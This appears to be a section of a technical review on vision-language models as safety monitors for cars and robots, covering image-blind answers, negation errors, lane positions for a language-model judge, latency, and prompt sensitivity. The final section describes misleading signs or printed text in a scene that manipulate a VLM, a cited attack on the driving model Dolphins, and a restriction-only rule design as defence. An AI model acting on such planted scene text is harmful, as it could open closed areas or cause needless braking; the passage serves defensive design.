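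### Answers that don't depend on the image

A VLM may give a sensible answer for the wrong reason. The answer to "Should the driver slow down?" is usually "yes" in rain, so a model can often be right without using the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models for this problem, using 520 road images and almost 27,000 yes-or-no questions.

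PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of the questions about bad weather correctly, but their errors differed. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the correct answer was "yes" (67.8%) or "no" (65.8%). SmolVLM got 85.8% right when the answer was "no" but only 43.8% when it was "yes", so a monitor relying on it would miss more than half of the bad weather conditions that were present. Qwen3.5 was similarly biased toward answering "safe" in the NEUPRO tests.

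When fog, rain or snow was edited into pictures taken in clear weather, the models changed their answers in only 29% of cases on average. Not every answer should change (a pedestrian is still there in the rain), so the ideal figure is unknown. But Moondream changed only 13% of its answers, which suggests that it made little use of the weather in the image.

Models often still gave confident driving advice when a blank image replaced the original. In the main test, the models had to answer "yes" or "no", so they could not indicate that there was nothing to see. But the same thing happened in a second test on selected failures, where the models also had to explain their answers.

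The models had particular trouble with negated questions. On weather questions containing "not", five of the six models scored at or only slightly above chance. Qwen2.5-VL reached 73.4%, but only 56.8% on a second set of questions about junctions. A symbolic monitor can avoid this problem by sending the VLM the question "Is the stop arm out?" and applying the "not" itself, which it always does correctly.

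Accuracy also depends on the type of question. On images of junctions, the models correctly answered 78% to 87% of questions about visible things, but 34% to 81% of questions about hazards. This supports using VLMs only for single facts and using written rules to draw the conclusion.

The six models Gangisetty and colleagues tested are all small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may depend less on such habits, but ordinary accuracy scores can't establish this, because a model can score well while relying on them. Ramdhan and colleagues got good results on weather with Gemini, for example, but report no test with blank or edited images. The results for small models are still relevant, because a car that can't rely on a network connection has to run its VLM on board.

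### Lane positions for a language-model judge

Better input can matter more than a better model. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that outputs both a planned trajectory and a written reason for it, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The study uses a language model to judge whether the trajectory matches the text.

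At first, the judge received the text and the trajectory's coordinates, measured from the car's initial heading. In the trash bin example, the lane bends to the right, so the trajectory ends 6.58 metres to the right in these coordinates and seems to contradict the text. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moves from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as the text describes.

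Adding such lane positions raised the F1 scores of all four judges, from a range of 0.56 to 0.62 to a range of 0.65 to 0.82. With the lane positions, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.71, higher than the 0.61 that the frontier model Claude Opus 5.5 scored without them. The researchers also adapted the judges' instructions to the new data, so the lane positions may not account for all the improvement.

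The judges also had trouble with "keep distance to the lead vehicle" because their data did not include the lead vehicle. A scene graph would contain both the lane and the vehicle. However, the lane positions in this experiment came from the simulator's map, so the scores don't cover cases where a car estimates its lanes from camera images. Claude Opus 5.5 received only text and numbers, so its result doesn't measure how well it uses images.

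Copying a driving model's explanations into the scene description risks introducing errors. In the same study, 43 of 150 texts from Alpamayo contained a claim that the camera images did not support, for instance that a vehicle was ahead in the car's lane when the vehicle was in the next lane. Only 16 of 42 texts about lane changes were usable.

When used as a safety monitor, the judge given lane positions flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories with every model. It also wrongly flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe trajectories, depending on the model. The test used only the 100 texts that human annotators had found reliable, but a car would have to select reliable texts without annotators.

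### Answers that arrive late

Most of these models are slow compared with a monitor that runs ten times a second. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h while each model produces an answer. The times come from different tasks and computers, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Study | Model and task | Time per answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, four road labels | 1.2 s | 16 m |
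| Ravichandran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, constraints | 4.1 s | 57 m |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 30B, constraints | 26.6 s | 369 m |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judging a trajectory | 3.8 s | 52 m |
| Yu and colleagues | Jev 1.14, judging a trajectory | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |

Jev is fast because it outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, but with lane positions it had the lowest F1 of the four judges, 0.65. An ordinary model can also lose accuracy when its output is shortened. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the written justification from CORE's output, the time fell from 4.1 to 2.8 seconds, but accuracy on safe regions fell from 91% to 61%.

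VLM-CASE handles the delay by running the VLM and the controller separately. The controller calculates a new command 20 times a second from the latest labels, which the VLM updates every two seconds. Including the VLM's computing time, a change in the road can take about 3.2 seconds to affect the limits. At 90 km/h, the car travels 80 metres in that time, although the camera may show the snow before the car reaches it.

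This arrangement suits facts that stay true much longer than the VLM takes to answer, such as the weather or the road surface, but not the colour of a traffic light or the distance to the van. The number of questions is also limited. At 1.2 seconds per question, asked one at a time, a VLM would need about 17 minutes to go through the 870 ordered pairs in a scene with 30 objects.

### Changes of wording and deliberate manipulation

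The answer can also depend on how the engineer words the question. When Gangisetty and colleagues rephrased their weather questions without changing the meaning, the models' answers stayed the same in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with only 55% to 61% for the second set of junction questions. The exact wording is therefore part of a predicate's definition, like a distance threshold. An engineer who edits the prompt or replaces the model has to test the predicate again.

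Other people can also influence a VLM's answer by placing misleading words or objects in the scene. VLMs can read text in images, so a poster or a printed shirt becomes part of their input. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that driving models inherit such weaknesses from the general-purpose models they build on, and cites a successful attack on the driving model Dolphins. It also notes that these models can report nonexistent objects even without an attacker, which can make a car brake for no reason.

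The damage a misleading sign can do depends on what the VLM's output can change. In VLM-CASE, even the most permissive labels only return the car to the fixed limits for a dry road in clear weather, so a sign cannot relax the limits beyond that. With those limits, however, the car failed half of the braking tests on snow. CORE is more exposed because its VLM also lists the places where the robot may go, so a misleading sign could cause it to allow an area that should be closed.

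An engineer can reduce this risk by letting the VLM add restrictions to a set of hand-written rules but never remove any. Someone who manipulates the VLM could then no longer lift a written restriction, but could still stop the robot by triggering a new one. For example, anyone could close a corridor to the robot, as they can to people, by putting out a wet floor sign.
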